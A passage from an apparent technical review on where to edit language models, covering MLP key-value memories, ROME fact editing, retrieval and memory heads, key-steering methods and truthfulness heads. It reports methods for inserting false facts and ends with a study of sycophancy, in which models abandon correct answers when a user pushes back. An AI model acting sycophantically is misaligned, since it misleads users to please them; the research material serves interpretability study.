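In the best comparison, which trained each vector for its own position, a vector between the last layer's attention and its MLP scored 38.8%, and one after the MLP scored 29.4%. Only the final matrix follows the last MLP, so a constant vector there promotes the same tokens in every context. In Qwen, the vector after the MLP mostly promoted "To" as the first word of the answer, and adding "To" to the prompt recovered about three quarters of its gain. A vector added before the MLP is more flexible because the MLP's response to it depends on the context.

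This advantage should be smaller in earlier layers, where later MLPs can still respond to an offset added after the current MLP. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were less clear, because skipping attention kept about 70% of the gain but no single head accounted for the rest. A vector trained directly before the last MLP still did as well as the original vector, at 19.9%.

### Linear and non-linear effects on later layers

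If later layers respond linearly, doubling an edit doubles its effect, and the gradient is enough to predict that effect. In *Lexical Reference Frames*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction on the vectors that attention blocks and MLPs normally add to the stream. They removed one vector at one token position, ran the rest of the model and recorded the change in the predicted token's score. They compared this change with two estimates, one that used only the gradient and one that recalculated the later layers with a simplified version of attention. The table gives the correlation of each estimate with the measured change.

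| Removed vector | Model | Gradient | Recalculated layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | SmolLM3-3B | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Attention output | OLMo3-7B | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| MLP output | SmolLM3-3B | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| MLP output | OLMo3-7B | 0.71 | 0.90 |

Gu and colleagues conclude that later layers respond almost linearly to attention outputs but far from linearly to MLP outputs. The contrast is convincing, but "almost linearly" is too strong. The gradient was calculated on the full model, so its correlation would be 1 if the response were perfectly linear. A correlation of 0.75 leaves over 40% of the variance unexplained. The recalculation does little better than the gradient for attention, partly because it simplifies the model.

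Gradients should therefore be more reliable for finding useful attention outputs than useful MLP outputs. Direct logit attribution, which doesn't account for anything later layers do, had a correlation of at most 0.18 with the measured effect for either component. This is a reason to be cautious about using it to select heads, although the test removed whole attention outputs rather than the outputs of single heads.

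The difference in linearity probably comes from the output vectors themselves, because attention and the MLP in the same layer add their outputs at almost the same depth, and nearly the same later layers process both. MLP outputs may be larger, for example, or point in directions to which later layers are more sensitive. The result therefore doesn't imply that offsets on MLP outputs have less predictable effects than offsets on heads. A small offset could have a nearly linear effect at either site, and a large one, such as ITI's shift of 15 standard deviations, could have a strongly non-linear effect even on a head.

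## How a model recalls a fact from its weights

Cost and position within the layer do not settle which component to edit, but another way to choose is to find which one a model mainly uses to answer a question. For facts, researchers have usually pointed to the MLP, mostly because of experiments on GPT-2 XL (released in 2019) and GPT-J (released in 2021). More recent work on newer models gives attention heads a larger role.

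### MLPs as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that an MLP works like a lookup table. If we leave out normalisation, an MLP's output is a sum over its hidden units:

$$m = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x) = \sum_j \sigma(k_j \cdot x)\, v_j$$

Unit j of the MLP has a key k_j, which is row j of W_1, and a value v_j, which is column j of W_2. They are unrelated to the keys and values in attention. If the residual stream x matches the key, the unit adds its value to the stream. A unit whose key matched "Eiffel Tower" and whose value made "Paris" more likely would store the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

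Geva and colleagues studied what keys respond to in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They picked 10 of the 4,096 units in each layer at random and collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each unit most. Graduate students then looked for patterns in each unit's texts, and found at least one for every unit and 3.6 on average. Patterns in the first nine layers were mostly superficial, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". More of the patterns in later layers concerned meaning, such as text about television shows.

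The evidence about values is weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the model's final matrix to find its top-scoring token. In the upper layers, that token matched the next word in the unit's strongest training example for up to 3.5% of units. This is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but most units show no such match. A typical input also activates hundreds of units per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-scoring token was not the top-scoring token of any single unit. An MLP may therefore store facts, but it seldom stores one fact per unit.

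The key-value account is still in use. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that people can interpret these units almost as well as they can interpret the features that sparse autoencoders extract.

### Tracing a fact through the network

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used causal tracing to test where a model recalls facts. This method runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of".

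1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and one records all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, one adds random noise to the codes of the subject's tokens ("Eiffel Tower") before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which subject the prompt is about, so "Paris" becomes less likely.
3. In the restored run, one adds the same noise but resets one activation, at one token and layer, to its value from the clean run. The rest of the network then runs as usual.

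If P is the probability of the correct answer, the damage and the repair are

$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}, \qquad \text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered P by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token after layer 15 (of 48) recovered 8.7 points, almost half. Restoring MLP outputs there recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

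Restoring an activation can help because the activation already contains the needed information or because later MLPs can compute that information from it. To tell these apart, Meng and colleagues restored the stream while holding the MLPs at that token to their corrupted outputs. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, but restoring higher layers still did. Holding attention fixed instead did not produce this difference. The MLPs in the middle layers therefore seem to turn the subject's name into information about the subject.

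*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) repeated the tracing on a two-layer model trained on synthetic facts and found that the first MLP had a larger effect than the second. This agrees with the original result, although a two-layer model has no middle layers.

### Changing one fact with a rank-one edit

Meng and colleagues next tried to change a fact by editing a single MLP. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats W_2 as a memory that maps keys to values. The key is now the whole vector of hidden activations, σ(W_1x), rather than one row of W_1.

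To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, ROME first computes a key k\* for the subject by averaging the hidden activations at "Tower" over several short random texts that end in "Eiffel Tower". It then uses gradient descent to find an MLP output v\* that makes the model answer "Rome". A penalty keeps the model's completion of "Eiffel Tower is a" about the same, so that the tower remains a tower. Finally, it changes W_2 so that k\* produces v\*:

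$$\hat W_2 = W_2 + \frac{(v_* - W_2 k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

C measures how the hidden activations vary together in ordinary text. Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the MLP's output changes by

$$(v_* - W_2 k_*)\;\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

The fraction determines how much of the edit spills over to other subjects. Suppose the first of two hidden units is often strongly active (C = 4), the second is less so (C = 1), and k\* = (1, 1). A subject with key (1, 0) gets 20% of the change, and one with key (0, 1) gets 80%. Without C, both would get 50%. ROME therefore puts more of the edit on units that are less active in ordinary text, which limits the damage to other facts.

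To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements to insert. The table shows results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of them. The first two columns give the share of cases in which the model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one. The last column gives the share in which the correct answer is still more probable than the new one for similar subjects, such as other buildings in Paris.

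| Method | Original prompt | Rephrased prompt | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with small weight changes only | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning either spread the new answer to other subjects or failed on rephrased prompts, while ROME mostly avoided both problems. But an edited fact works in only one direction. If the model is edited to place the Space Needle in a new city, its answer to a question about that city's famous landmark doesn't change.

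A successful edit doesn't by itself show that the model normally keeps facts in W_2, because the algebra works for any matrix. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the same edit to several matrices in Mamba, a language model built without attention. Comparing edits at different locations gives better evidence. ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, and generalised best at layer 18, close to where tracing had found the largest effect. But *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) disputes that tracing predicts where edits work.

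### Recall in three steps

To complete the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", a model has to get information about the tower from the token "Tower" to the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how this happens in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. For each of two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they used about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly. They describe three steps, which would work as follows for the Eiffel Tower prompt.

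1. **Enrichment.** "Tower" is the first position where the model has read the whole name. Early MLPs add information about the subject there, such as Paris, France and iron.
2. **Relation.** Attention carries information from "is located in the city" to the last token, "of". The stream there now reflects that the answer should be the city where something is located.
3. **Extraction.** In a later layer, an attention head at "of" attends to "Tower" and writes a vector that favours "Paris".

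Geva and colleagues found evidence for enrichment by applying the model's final matrix to the residual stream at the subject's last token and taking the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", GPT-2 XL's list included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". They measured the share of these tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words. This share rose through the layers to almost 50%, while the average of the subject's initial token embeddings gave only 4% in GPT-2 XL and 12% in GPT-J. They then set the outputs of attention or the MLPs to zero over ten layers at a time and found that the early MLPs were the main source of this information.

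To find the other two steps, they prevented the last token from attending to certain earlier tokens over a few layers at a time. Blocking the subject's tokens lowered the probability of the answer most in the middle and upper layers, by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens had its largest effect in earlier layers, where it lowered the probability by 35 to 45%. The relation therefore reaches the last token before the information about the subject does.

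Heads may do more than copy in the third step. Leaving out normalisation, a head at "of" that attends to "Tower" with weight A adds

$$A\; W_O^h\, W_V^h\, x_{\text{Tower}}$$

to the stream. The enriched stream at "Tower" contains many attributes, and the head's own matrices determine which of them get through. Geva and colleagues found that these matrices often encode links between subjects and attributes. If a head turns landmarks into their cities, some of the model's knowledge is in the head, and an edit to the MLPs leaves that part untouched.

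Geva and colleagues saw attention extract the answer in about 70% of predictions, so the account is incomplete even for these simple prompts. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) also found that the steps overlap. Some heads take information from both the subject and the relation, and some information about the subject reaches the relation's tokens early.

### Editing attention weights instead

If MLPs hold most of the facts, changing a fact should be harder through attention weights than through MLP weights. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) found this to be true. Its method, MEND, trains small networks that turn the gradient for a single correction into a better weight update. The paper tested MEND on either the two MLP matrices or the four attention matrices of the same layers. The table gives average accuracy on the corrected example and on variants of it.

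| Model | Attention matrices | MLP matrices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo (2.7B) | 73% | 81% |
| GPT-J (6B) | 54% | 88% |
| T5-XL (2.8B) | 63% | 88% |
| T5-XXL (11B) | 78% | 89% |

Mitchell and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that MLPs store high-level concepts, as the key-value account implies. The other is that MLPs have more parameters to change. In the standard design, a layer has 8d² parameters in its MLP and 4d² in its attention block, and the ratio is about the same in LLaMA-2-7B. Testing the second explanation would require giving both edits the same number of parameters, which Mitchell and colleagues didn't do.

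MEND's results for GPT-Neo and GPT-J are also weak evidence about factual recall, because the task was to make the model continue a Wikipedia passage with ten particular tokens. Only the T5 models answered factual questions. MEND also edited the last few layers of each model, well after the middle layers where Meng and colleagues located recall, and editing a late MLP can change the answer even if recall happens elsewhere.

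Meng and colleagues made a similar comparison by editing GPT-2 XL to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. In one edit, they fine-tuned the query, key and value matrices of layer 33, where attention had a large effect in the tracing experiment. The edited model produced the new location when given the original prompt, but when asked what the Eiffel Tower was, it still described it as a symbol of France. After a ROME edit, the model described the tower as a symbol of Rome and placed it across from St. Peter's Basilica.

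This fits the three-step account, since ROME changes the information at "Tower" that later heads use for many different questions. But the difference between the two edits may be partly due to their different methods. The attention edit used fine-tuning limited to small weight changes, which also handled rephrased prompts badly in the CounterFact test.

### When the old answer returns

In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe "superficial editing", in which an edit seems to succeed but fails when the prompt contains certain extra text. In their example, an edit changes the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, and the model completes "The President of the United States is" with the new name. If the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes first, the model goes back to Biden. A purely MLP-based account of recall would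 not predict this, because it implies that replacing the association in the MLP replaces the fact.

Xie and colleagues tested seven editing methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 models, using three kinds of added text: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, repetitions of the old answer, and a question like the one about Biden. ROME's edits to the Llama model all succeeded on the plain prompt, but the old answer came back in 55% of cases with the summary, 62% with the repetitions and 38% with the question. These figures overstate how common the problem is, because they kept only test cases in which the old answer had already returned after an edit with at least one of three methods.

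To locate the cause, they read off which answer the residual stream favoured at each layer. At the subject's last token, the added text weakened the new answer in the early layers, but the old answer still ranked below it, so the edit had worked where ROME applied it. The old answer overtook the new one only in later layers, at the last token of the prompt, because attention strengthened it there. The MLPs' outputs at that token favoured the old answer less than their inputs did.

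Switching off the later heads that most favoured the old answer reduced that answer's probability in the ROME-edited Llama model from 57% to 36%. The new answer's probability rose only from 16% to 21%, so the old one was still more likely. Results for the Qwen models were similar. These heads account for only part of the reversal.

Xie and colleagues conclude that the heads store the original knowledge. A simpler possibility is that they copy the old answer from the prompt. All three kinds of added text are about the old answer and normally name it, so a head that copies names from context would produce the same pattern without storing anything about presidents. One could test this by adding text about an unrelated politician and seeing whether the same heads promote that name. Either way, a successful MLP edit doesn't guarantee that the model will give the new answer, because later heads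 can bring in a different one.

In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) measured how much each attention block and MLP contributed to the old and new answers before and after 120 successful edits to GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2-7B. With all four editing methods they tried, including ROME, most of the added support for the new answer came from attention in the middle and late layers. Attention and the MLPs together suppressed the old answer. They then used these findings to choose where to steer.

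This is compatible with the MLP account, and with ROME changing only an MLP, because the measure attributes the answer to the component that writes it to the stream at the end of the prompt. If an edited MLP adds "Rome" at the token "Tower" and a head carries it to the last token, the measure attributes the answer to the head. The three-step account predicts this pattern, so the pattern doesn't show that facts are stored in attention.

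### Replacing a fact and steering towards truth

Evidence about where to edit a fact may not apply to steering for truthfulness, because the two tasks require different changes. ROME replaces one association with an answer specified in advance. How much this changes the MLP's output depends on how closely the current key matches the subject's key, whereas a fixed offset changes the output by the same amount for every subject.

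An offset that makes a model more truthful on questions that weren't used to find it must change something those questions have in common. It might make the model favor what it has learned from reliable sources over popular myths, or make it more cautious. In the knuckle-cracking example, the model may have learned both the arthritis myth and the correct answer. ROME could weaken the association between knuckle-cracking and arthritis, but this would not help with the other 816 questions in TruthfulQA. A truthfulness edit has to change which of its learned answers the model gives.

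A model may store both a true answer and a more common false one in one component and choose between them in another. Early MLPs might add both answers to the residual stream at the subject's last token, and later attention heads might pass on the more common one. In that case, editing the heads could make the model more truthful even if every fact were stored in the MLPs. The choice could also depend on later MLPs, or on many components at once. Experiments like Meng and colleagues' can't distinguish these possibilities, because they use prompts with one correct answer and measure how well the model recalls it. In CounterFact, an edit succeeds if the model then gives a false answer a higher probability than the true one.

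Superficial editing is more like the problem of truthfulness, because the edited model can produce either of two answers to the same question. Switching off a few later heads shifted probability from the old answer to the new one in all three models that Xie and colleagues tested. This suggests that heads may affect which answer a model gives. However, the added text in those prompts suggested one of the answers, and a TruthfulQA question usually has no such text for the model to copy from.

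## Attention heads that look up information in the context

A language model often has to take an answer from its prompt rather than from its weights, for example when a user pastes in a report and asks about it. Only attention moves information between token positions, so some heads must find the relevant passage and move its content to the position where the model writes the answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues traced much of this retrieval to a small set of heads, which they named retrieval heads (*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, 2024).

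### The needle test and the retrieval score

Wu and colleagues found these heads with the needle-in-a-haystack test, which places a short statement (the needle) somewhere in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks a question that can be answered only from the needle. One needle was the statement that the best way to spend time in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. They checked that the models couldn't answer the questions from memory, so a correct answer had to come from the text.

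As the model writes each token of its answer, a head counts as copying that token if its largest attention weight falls on the same token in the needle. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle that it copies:

$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{\text{needle tokens the head copies}}{\text{tokens in the needle}}$$

Suppose the needle has ten tokens. When the model writes "Dolores", a head attends most to "Dolores" in the needle, and it does the same for "sandwich", "Park" and "sunny". For the other six tokens, it attends most to something else. The head's score on this test is 4/10, or 0.4. If it scores 0.4 on half of the tests and 0 on the rest, its average score is 0.2.

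Wu and colleagues ran about 600 tests on each model, combining three needles, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and ten positions in the text. They counted a head as a retrieval head if its average score was above 0.1. In the Llama, Mistral, Yi and Qwen models they tested, 3 to 6% of heads met this threshold, or 31 to 61 heads in a model with 1,024, and 45 to 73% scored zero. In a version of Llama-2-7B trained on long texts, the 12 strongest heads copied at least one token in every test. Weaker heads responded only to certain texts or to part of a needle, such as "in Dolores Park".

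Further training hardly changes which heads look up information in the context. The head scores of a base model and its variants had a correlation above 0.8, whether the extra training was for long texts or for chat. The correlation between model families was below 0.1, but this is little evidence that the families differ, because the numbering of heads is arbitrary and two families could have the same kinds of heads in different places.

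### What happens when retrieval heads are off

Wu and colleagues then masked heads, which removes their contribution, and repeated the needle test with new needles. After they masked the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100. Masking 50 other heads at random lowered scores much less.

Masking more retrieval heads made the answers worse. With only the strongest heads masked, a model might recall the sandwich but leave out Dolores Park. With more masked, it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead, in a fluent sentence. When an unmasked model made up an answer, its retrieval heads attended mostly to the first token of the text, which carries little information. When it copied the wrong sentence, the heads were active but attended to the wrong part of the text.

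The heads also matter for more realistic tasks. On questions about recent news articles, masking the heads lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, by up to 23.1%. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, masking had little effect when the model answered immediately but a clear effect when it reasoned step by step, because it has to refer back to the question and its earlier steps.

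The experiment suggests that retrieval heads matter little for short, immediate answers to TruthfulQA questions, which don't include a passage to consult. Wu and colleagues presume that these answers come from knowledge stored in the MLPs. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it leaves around 95% of the heads in place, including any that extract stored facts.

### Different tests select different heads

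The retrieval score detects only literal copying. A head that finds the right paragraph for the model to paraphrase may score zero. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore measure how much attention the question pays to the relevant passages:

$$\text{QRscore}_h = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i \in q}\;\sum_{j \in D^*} A^h_{ij}$$

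Here q is the set of tokens in the question, and D\* contains the tokens of all relevant passages. A head's score doesn't depend on the model's answer. If a question has two tokens, and a head gives the relevant passages 30% of its attention from the first and 50% from the second, its score is 0.4.

Zhang and colleagues calculated this score on 70 questions from LongMemEval, a test about long chat histories. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, only eight of the top 32 heads were also in the top 32 by the copying score. Masking the query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Masking the copying heads did much less damage, even though Zhang and colleagues had used that test to find them.

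Zhang and colleagues changed both the score and the example questions, so they also tested each change separately. They ranked the passages in LongMemEval using attention from 16 heads and measured how many of the relevant passages were ranked at the top.

| Heads used for ranking | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random heads | 59.8% | 57.2% |
| All heads | 73.2% | 67.1% |
| Copying score, needle test | 81.5% | 70.7% |
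| QRscore, needle test | 83.4% | 79.7% |
| QRscore, LongMemEval | 85.6% | 83.2% |

The new score and the more natural questions help about equally in Llama, while the score produces most of the gain in Qwen. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that heads selected by copying transfer poorly to other domains. But the heads they found using questions about chats worked well for checking claims about whole books.

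Other comparisons show similar disagreement. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) reports that, of the heads selected by at least one of two detection methods, only 22% were selected by both in a Qwen model and 47% in an OLMo model. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) selects heads for ranking search results. Its top eight heads in Llama-3.1-8B included three of the top eight query-focused heads but none of the top eight from the needle test. Which heads count as retrieval heads therefore depends on the test, so heads for steering are best selected on a task close to the intended one.

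### Training a model to use its retrieval heads

In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) used masking to create training data. Their method, RetMask, has a model answer ordinary user requests twice, once normally and once with its retrieval heads masked. It then trains the model to prefer the normal answers. No human or other model has to judge which answer is better.

This raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average on HELMET, a set of long-text tasks, from 46.40 to 48.68 with inputs of 128,000 tokens. The largest relative gains were in writing answers with citations (3.09 to 5.25) and ranking passages (13.73 to 18.16). Masking other heads instead raised the average to 47.19, so about 1.5 of the 2.3 points depend on choosing retrieval heads. The retrieval scores of the masked heads rose by 0.051 on average, compared with 0.001 for other heads.

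The evidence is weaker for Qwen3-8B, whose score rose from 44.73 to 45.62 at the same length, while masking random heads gave a higher score of 45.86. Ma and Okazaki attribute this to Qwen3 spreading retrieval over more heads, so the remaining heads can compensate for the masked ones. The same redundancy could weaken a steering edit that targets only a few heads.

### Heads that activate next-word units in the MLP

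A model also uses context to predict words that don't appear in that context. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, studied how heads and MLPs do this together. They used the key-value account of MLPs, in which hidden unit j has a key k_j and a value v_j, and looked for heads in GPT-2 Large that activate units associated with a particular next word.

1. Find units whose value closely matches the code e_t of a single token t, by calculating the largest v_j · e_t over all tokens. Keep the top 40 units in each of the last five layers.
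2. Run 10,000 text samples through the model and keep the 20 that activate each unit most.
3. For each text, measure how much every head in the same or an earlier layer contributes to the unit's input, (W_O^h z^h) · k_j. Call a head active if its contribution is more than two standard deviations above the average.
4. Take heads that are active for 25 to 75% of the texts, and have GPT-4 describe what distinguishes those texts from the rest.
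5. Have GPT-4 use the description to predict whether the head will be active on ten new texts.

One unit makes the model more likely to predict the word "as". An attention head activates this unit after "will be available as early" and "would reach as high", but not after "other kinds of work, such". The head responds to comparisons that need a second "as". Another unit promotes "number". One head activates it in phrases about rankings, such as "debuted at number one", and a different head activates it in phrases about phone and passport numbers.

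The descriptions were only modestly predictive, with an average score of 0.575, where guessing would give about 0.5. Setting a head's output to zero lowered the probability of the expected word more on texts where the head was active than where it was inactive, but the change was small. Neo and colleagues suggest that other heads may respond to the same contexts or take over when one is missing. They tested only GPT-2 and Pythia models, all with fewer than two billion parameters.

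If larger models work this way too, it matters whether a head edit uses an offset or a scaling factor. An offset adds roughly the same amount to the unit's input in every text, so it would promote "as" even where the word doesn't fit. Scaling multiplies the head's existing contribution, so it strengthens the unit mainly in the contexts the head responds to.

### When memory and context disagree

A prompt can also contradict what a model has memorised. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" The model can answer "Paris" from memory or "Rome" from the prompt.

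One experiment on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J blocked the last token's attention to different parts of a prompt, such as one falsely stating that the capital of France is Rome. In cases where GPT-2 XL answered from memory, blocking attention to "Rome" in the middle and late layers made "Paris" more likely, while blocking attention to "France" in the false statement made it less likely. The model therefore extracts the memorised answer from "France" and copies the competing one from "Rome". Some late heads, called memory heads, mainly extract the memorised answer, while others, called context heads, mainly copy the one in the prompt.

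Jin and colleagues identified context heads and memory heads by measuring each head's effect on the answer, then switched off one group at a time. On questions about capital cities, averaged over eight models, switching off context heads raised the share of answers from memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, and switching off memory heads raised the share of answers from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%. The memorised answer is always the true one in this test, so favouring memory makes the model more truthful. It would make the model less truthful for a user who supplies a document with newer information.

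A head's role as a context head or a memory head may not be fixed. When the prompt contained both the true and the false capital, GPT-2 XL gave the true one 97.6% of the time, but it copied the answer from the prompt instead of retrieving it from memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) also describes results from ParaConflict, a 2025 benchmark, showing that context heads and memory heads can swap roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. Editing a single head may therefore push the model towards memory in one prompt and towards the context in another.

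### Wrong memories and misread passages

A model may give a false answer because it learned a false claim in training, such as the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, or because it misread a passage in the prompt that contains the right answer. One way to tell the difference is to ask the question without the passage. If the model still gives the same false answer, the answer probably comes from training. If it doesn't, the passage played a part, either because the model misread it or because the passage itself is wrong.

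Offsets are a plausible remedy for a wrong memory, since they can favour one kind of answer over another across many questions. They are a poor remedy for misreading. Suppose a report gives a company's profits for two years, and a head should copy the figure for 2024. Its attention scores are 2 for the right figure and 3 for the wrong one, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.27 and 0.73. With v₁ and v₂ for the two figures' value vectors, the head's output is

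$$z = 0.27\,v_1 + 0.73\,v_2$$

Changing the head's output to v₁ would take an offset of 0.73(v₁ − v₂), which is different for every report. Adding a fixed offset to the output leaves the head's attention weights unchanged. Raising the first attention score from 2 to 4 would give the correct figure a weight of 0.73, whatever the two figures are.

Changing an attention score requires editing the query, the key or the attention weights. Editing the query at one position changes how that position distributes its attention over earlier tokens. Editing a token's key changes how much attention the token receives from every later position, so key edits are the natural choice for emphasising part of a prompt.

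### Steering attention by editing keys

*Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SEKA (Spectral Editing Key Amplification), which adapts spectral editing from MLP outputs to attention by editing keys. The user marks the tokens that the model should attend to more.

To prepare the edit, SEKA records the keys of passages under three conditions: the passage alone, with a question it answers, and with an irrelevant question. As in spectral editing, a singular value decomposition then yields two projections for each set of keys. P⁺ keeps the directions that vary most with the keys from the relevant condition, and P⁻ keeps those that vary least with the keys from the irrelevant one. At run time, SEKA changes the key of each marked token j to

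$$k_j' = k_j + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(g^+ P^+ k_j + g^- P^- k_j\right)$$

where g⁺ and g⁻ set the strength. The attention score from token i therefore rises by

$$\frac{q_i \cdot \left(g^+ P^+ k_j + g^- P^- k_j\right)}{2\sqrt{d_h}}$$

if this number is positive. SEKA edits only keys that shift enough between relevant and irrelevant questions, which are mostly in the middle and late layers. In models with grouped-query attention, one key edit affects every head that shares the key.

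An older method, PASTA, rescales the attention weights after the softmax. It needs the complete table of weights, which has 19 million entries per head for a prompt of 4,362 tokens. FlashAttention, a widely used program for computing attention, saves memory by never storing this table. SEKA works with FlashAttention, unlike PASTA, because it changes the keys before the model computes the attention weights. On prompts averaging 4,362 tokens, SEKA increased Qwen3-8B's running time from 0.55 to 0.58 seconds, and PASTA increased it to 1.58 seconds. For ten prompts at once, SEKA added 0.03 gigabytes of memory and PASTA added 23 gigabytes.

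One test used facts from CounterFact in prompts that give an old fact, then a new one, then a question. Li, Niu and colleagues used SEKA to highlight the new fact and measured how often the model gave the new fact a higher probability than the old one.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 45.00 | 45.34 |
| Asterisks around the new fact | 57.70 | 48.72 |
| PASTA | 97.16 | 68.30 |
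| SEKA | 99.02 | 98.86 |
| SEKA with random projections | 94.96 | 63.08 |

Random projections achieve most of the gain on Qwen3-4B, so much of the benefit on that model comes from the user marking the right tokens. A random projection probably helps because it keeps part of the match between query and key, so adding it back amplifies attention that the marked token already receives. The learned directions matter far more on Gemma3-12B.

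Highlighting can also help with long prompts, where models often miss information in the middle. In prompts with 30 passages, highlighting roughly the middle two thirds of them made Qwen3 models better at finding answers there. Highlighting every passage helped less with those answers and sometimes made results for them worse.

SEKA makes a model follow the marked text, whether or not that text is true. The "new" facts in CounterFact are false, so a higher score on this test means the model gives more false answers. The method can correct a misreading only if a person or another program has already identified which part of the prompt to trust.

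### Do retrieval heads overlap with truthfulness heads?

No published study seems to have measured how many retrieval heads are also among the heads that ITI or similar methods select for truthfulness. The closest work is by Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*. They trained a probe on each head, much as ITI does, but gave the model a context along with each question and answer. A head's Truth Score is its probe's accuracy at telling true answers from hallucinated ones. They then scaled each head's output by

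$$g^h = 1 + \lambda\,\operatorname{norm}(S^h)$$

where S^h is the Truth Score and λ the strength. This improved results on HaluEval and on two tests of describing images.

Choi and colleagues found that heads with high Truth Scores attend to the evidence relevant to the question, as one would expect of retrieval heads. The scores in base models also correlate at about 0.77 to 0.98 with those in versions trained further to process images. But a probe can detect information that a head receives from earlier layers, so a high Truth Score doesn't show that the head itself looked anything up. The heads' position is also weak evidence of retrieval. In one model, layers 10 to 31 contain 80% of the top 20 heads, but they also contain 69% of all heads.

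The heads that *Inference-Time Intervention* (ITI) edits seem to overlap at most partly with retrieval heads. ITI's most accurate probes were mostly on heads in the early and middle layers of LLaMA-7B, while retrieval heads are almost all in the middle and late layers. ITI also trained its probes on questions and answers without a passage, so a retrieval head would have had little text to retrieve from.

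A comparison would be simple, because Llama-2-7B is small and researchers have already used it for both kinds of work. If 50 of its 1,024 heads are retrieval heads and ITI selects 48, about two heads would appear on both lists by chance. A much larger overlap would suggest that the two methods partly identify the same mechanism. Masking the shared heads could then show whether performance on both TruthfulQA and the needle test depends on them.

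## Experiments that edit both components

How a model recalls facts or searches its context suggests where an edit might work, but testing this directly requires editing both components of the same model. SEA beats ITI on TruthfulQA, but the two methods differ in how they edit as well as where, so the result doesn't show which component is better to edit. A fair comparison would find the directions in the same way for both components, tune both equally and match the size of the edits. Size is hard to match because an MLP edit changes thousands of numbers in one place, while a head edit changes a hundred or so in each of many places.

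Four studies from 2026 come closer to such a comparison. In these studies, editing attention heads or whole attention outputs works better for sycophancy, truthfulness and rewriting facts. Editing MLPs works better for shortening a model's reasoning and, in some models, for common-sense questions.

### Sycophancy

A sycophantic model agrees with its user even when this makes its answers less accurate. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied one form of this, in which a model answers a question correctly, the user says "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model switches to a wrong answer. The sycophancy rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model changes to wrong ones after this challenge.

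The study used TruthfulQA questions with two small models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, and GPT-4o as the judge. It trained linear probes to distinguish dialogues in which the model gave in from dialogues in which it stood firm. In Gemma, the best probe on the residual stream was 99.6% accurate, and the best on an MLP output was 97.3% accurate. Probes were accurate on only a few attention heads, all in the middle layers. Part of this accuracy may come from recognising an apology, since a model that gives in usually apologises first.

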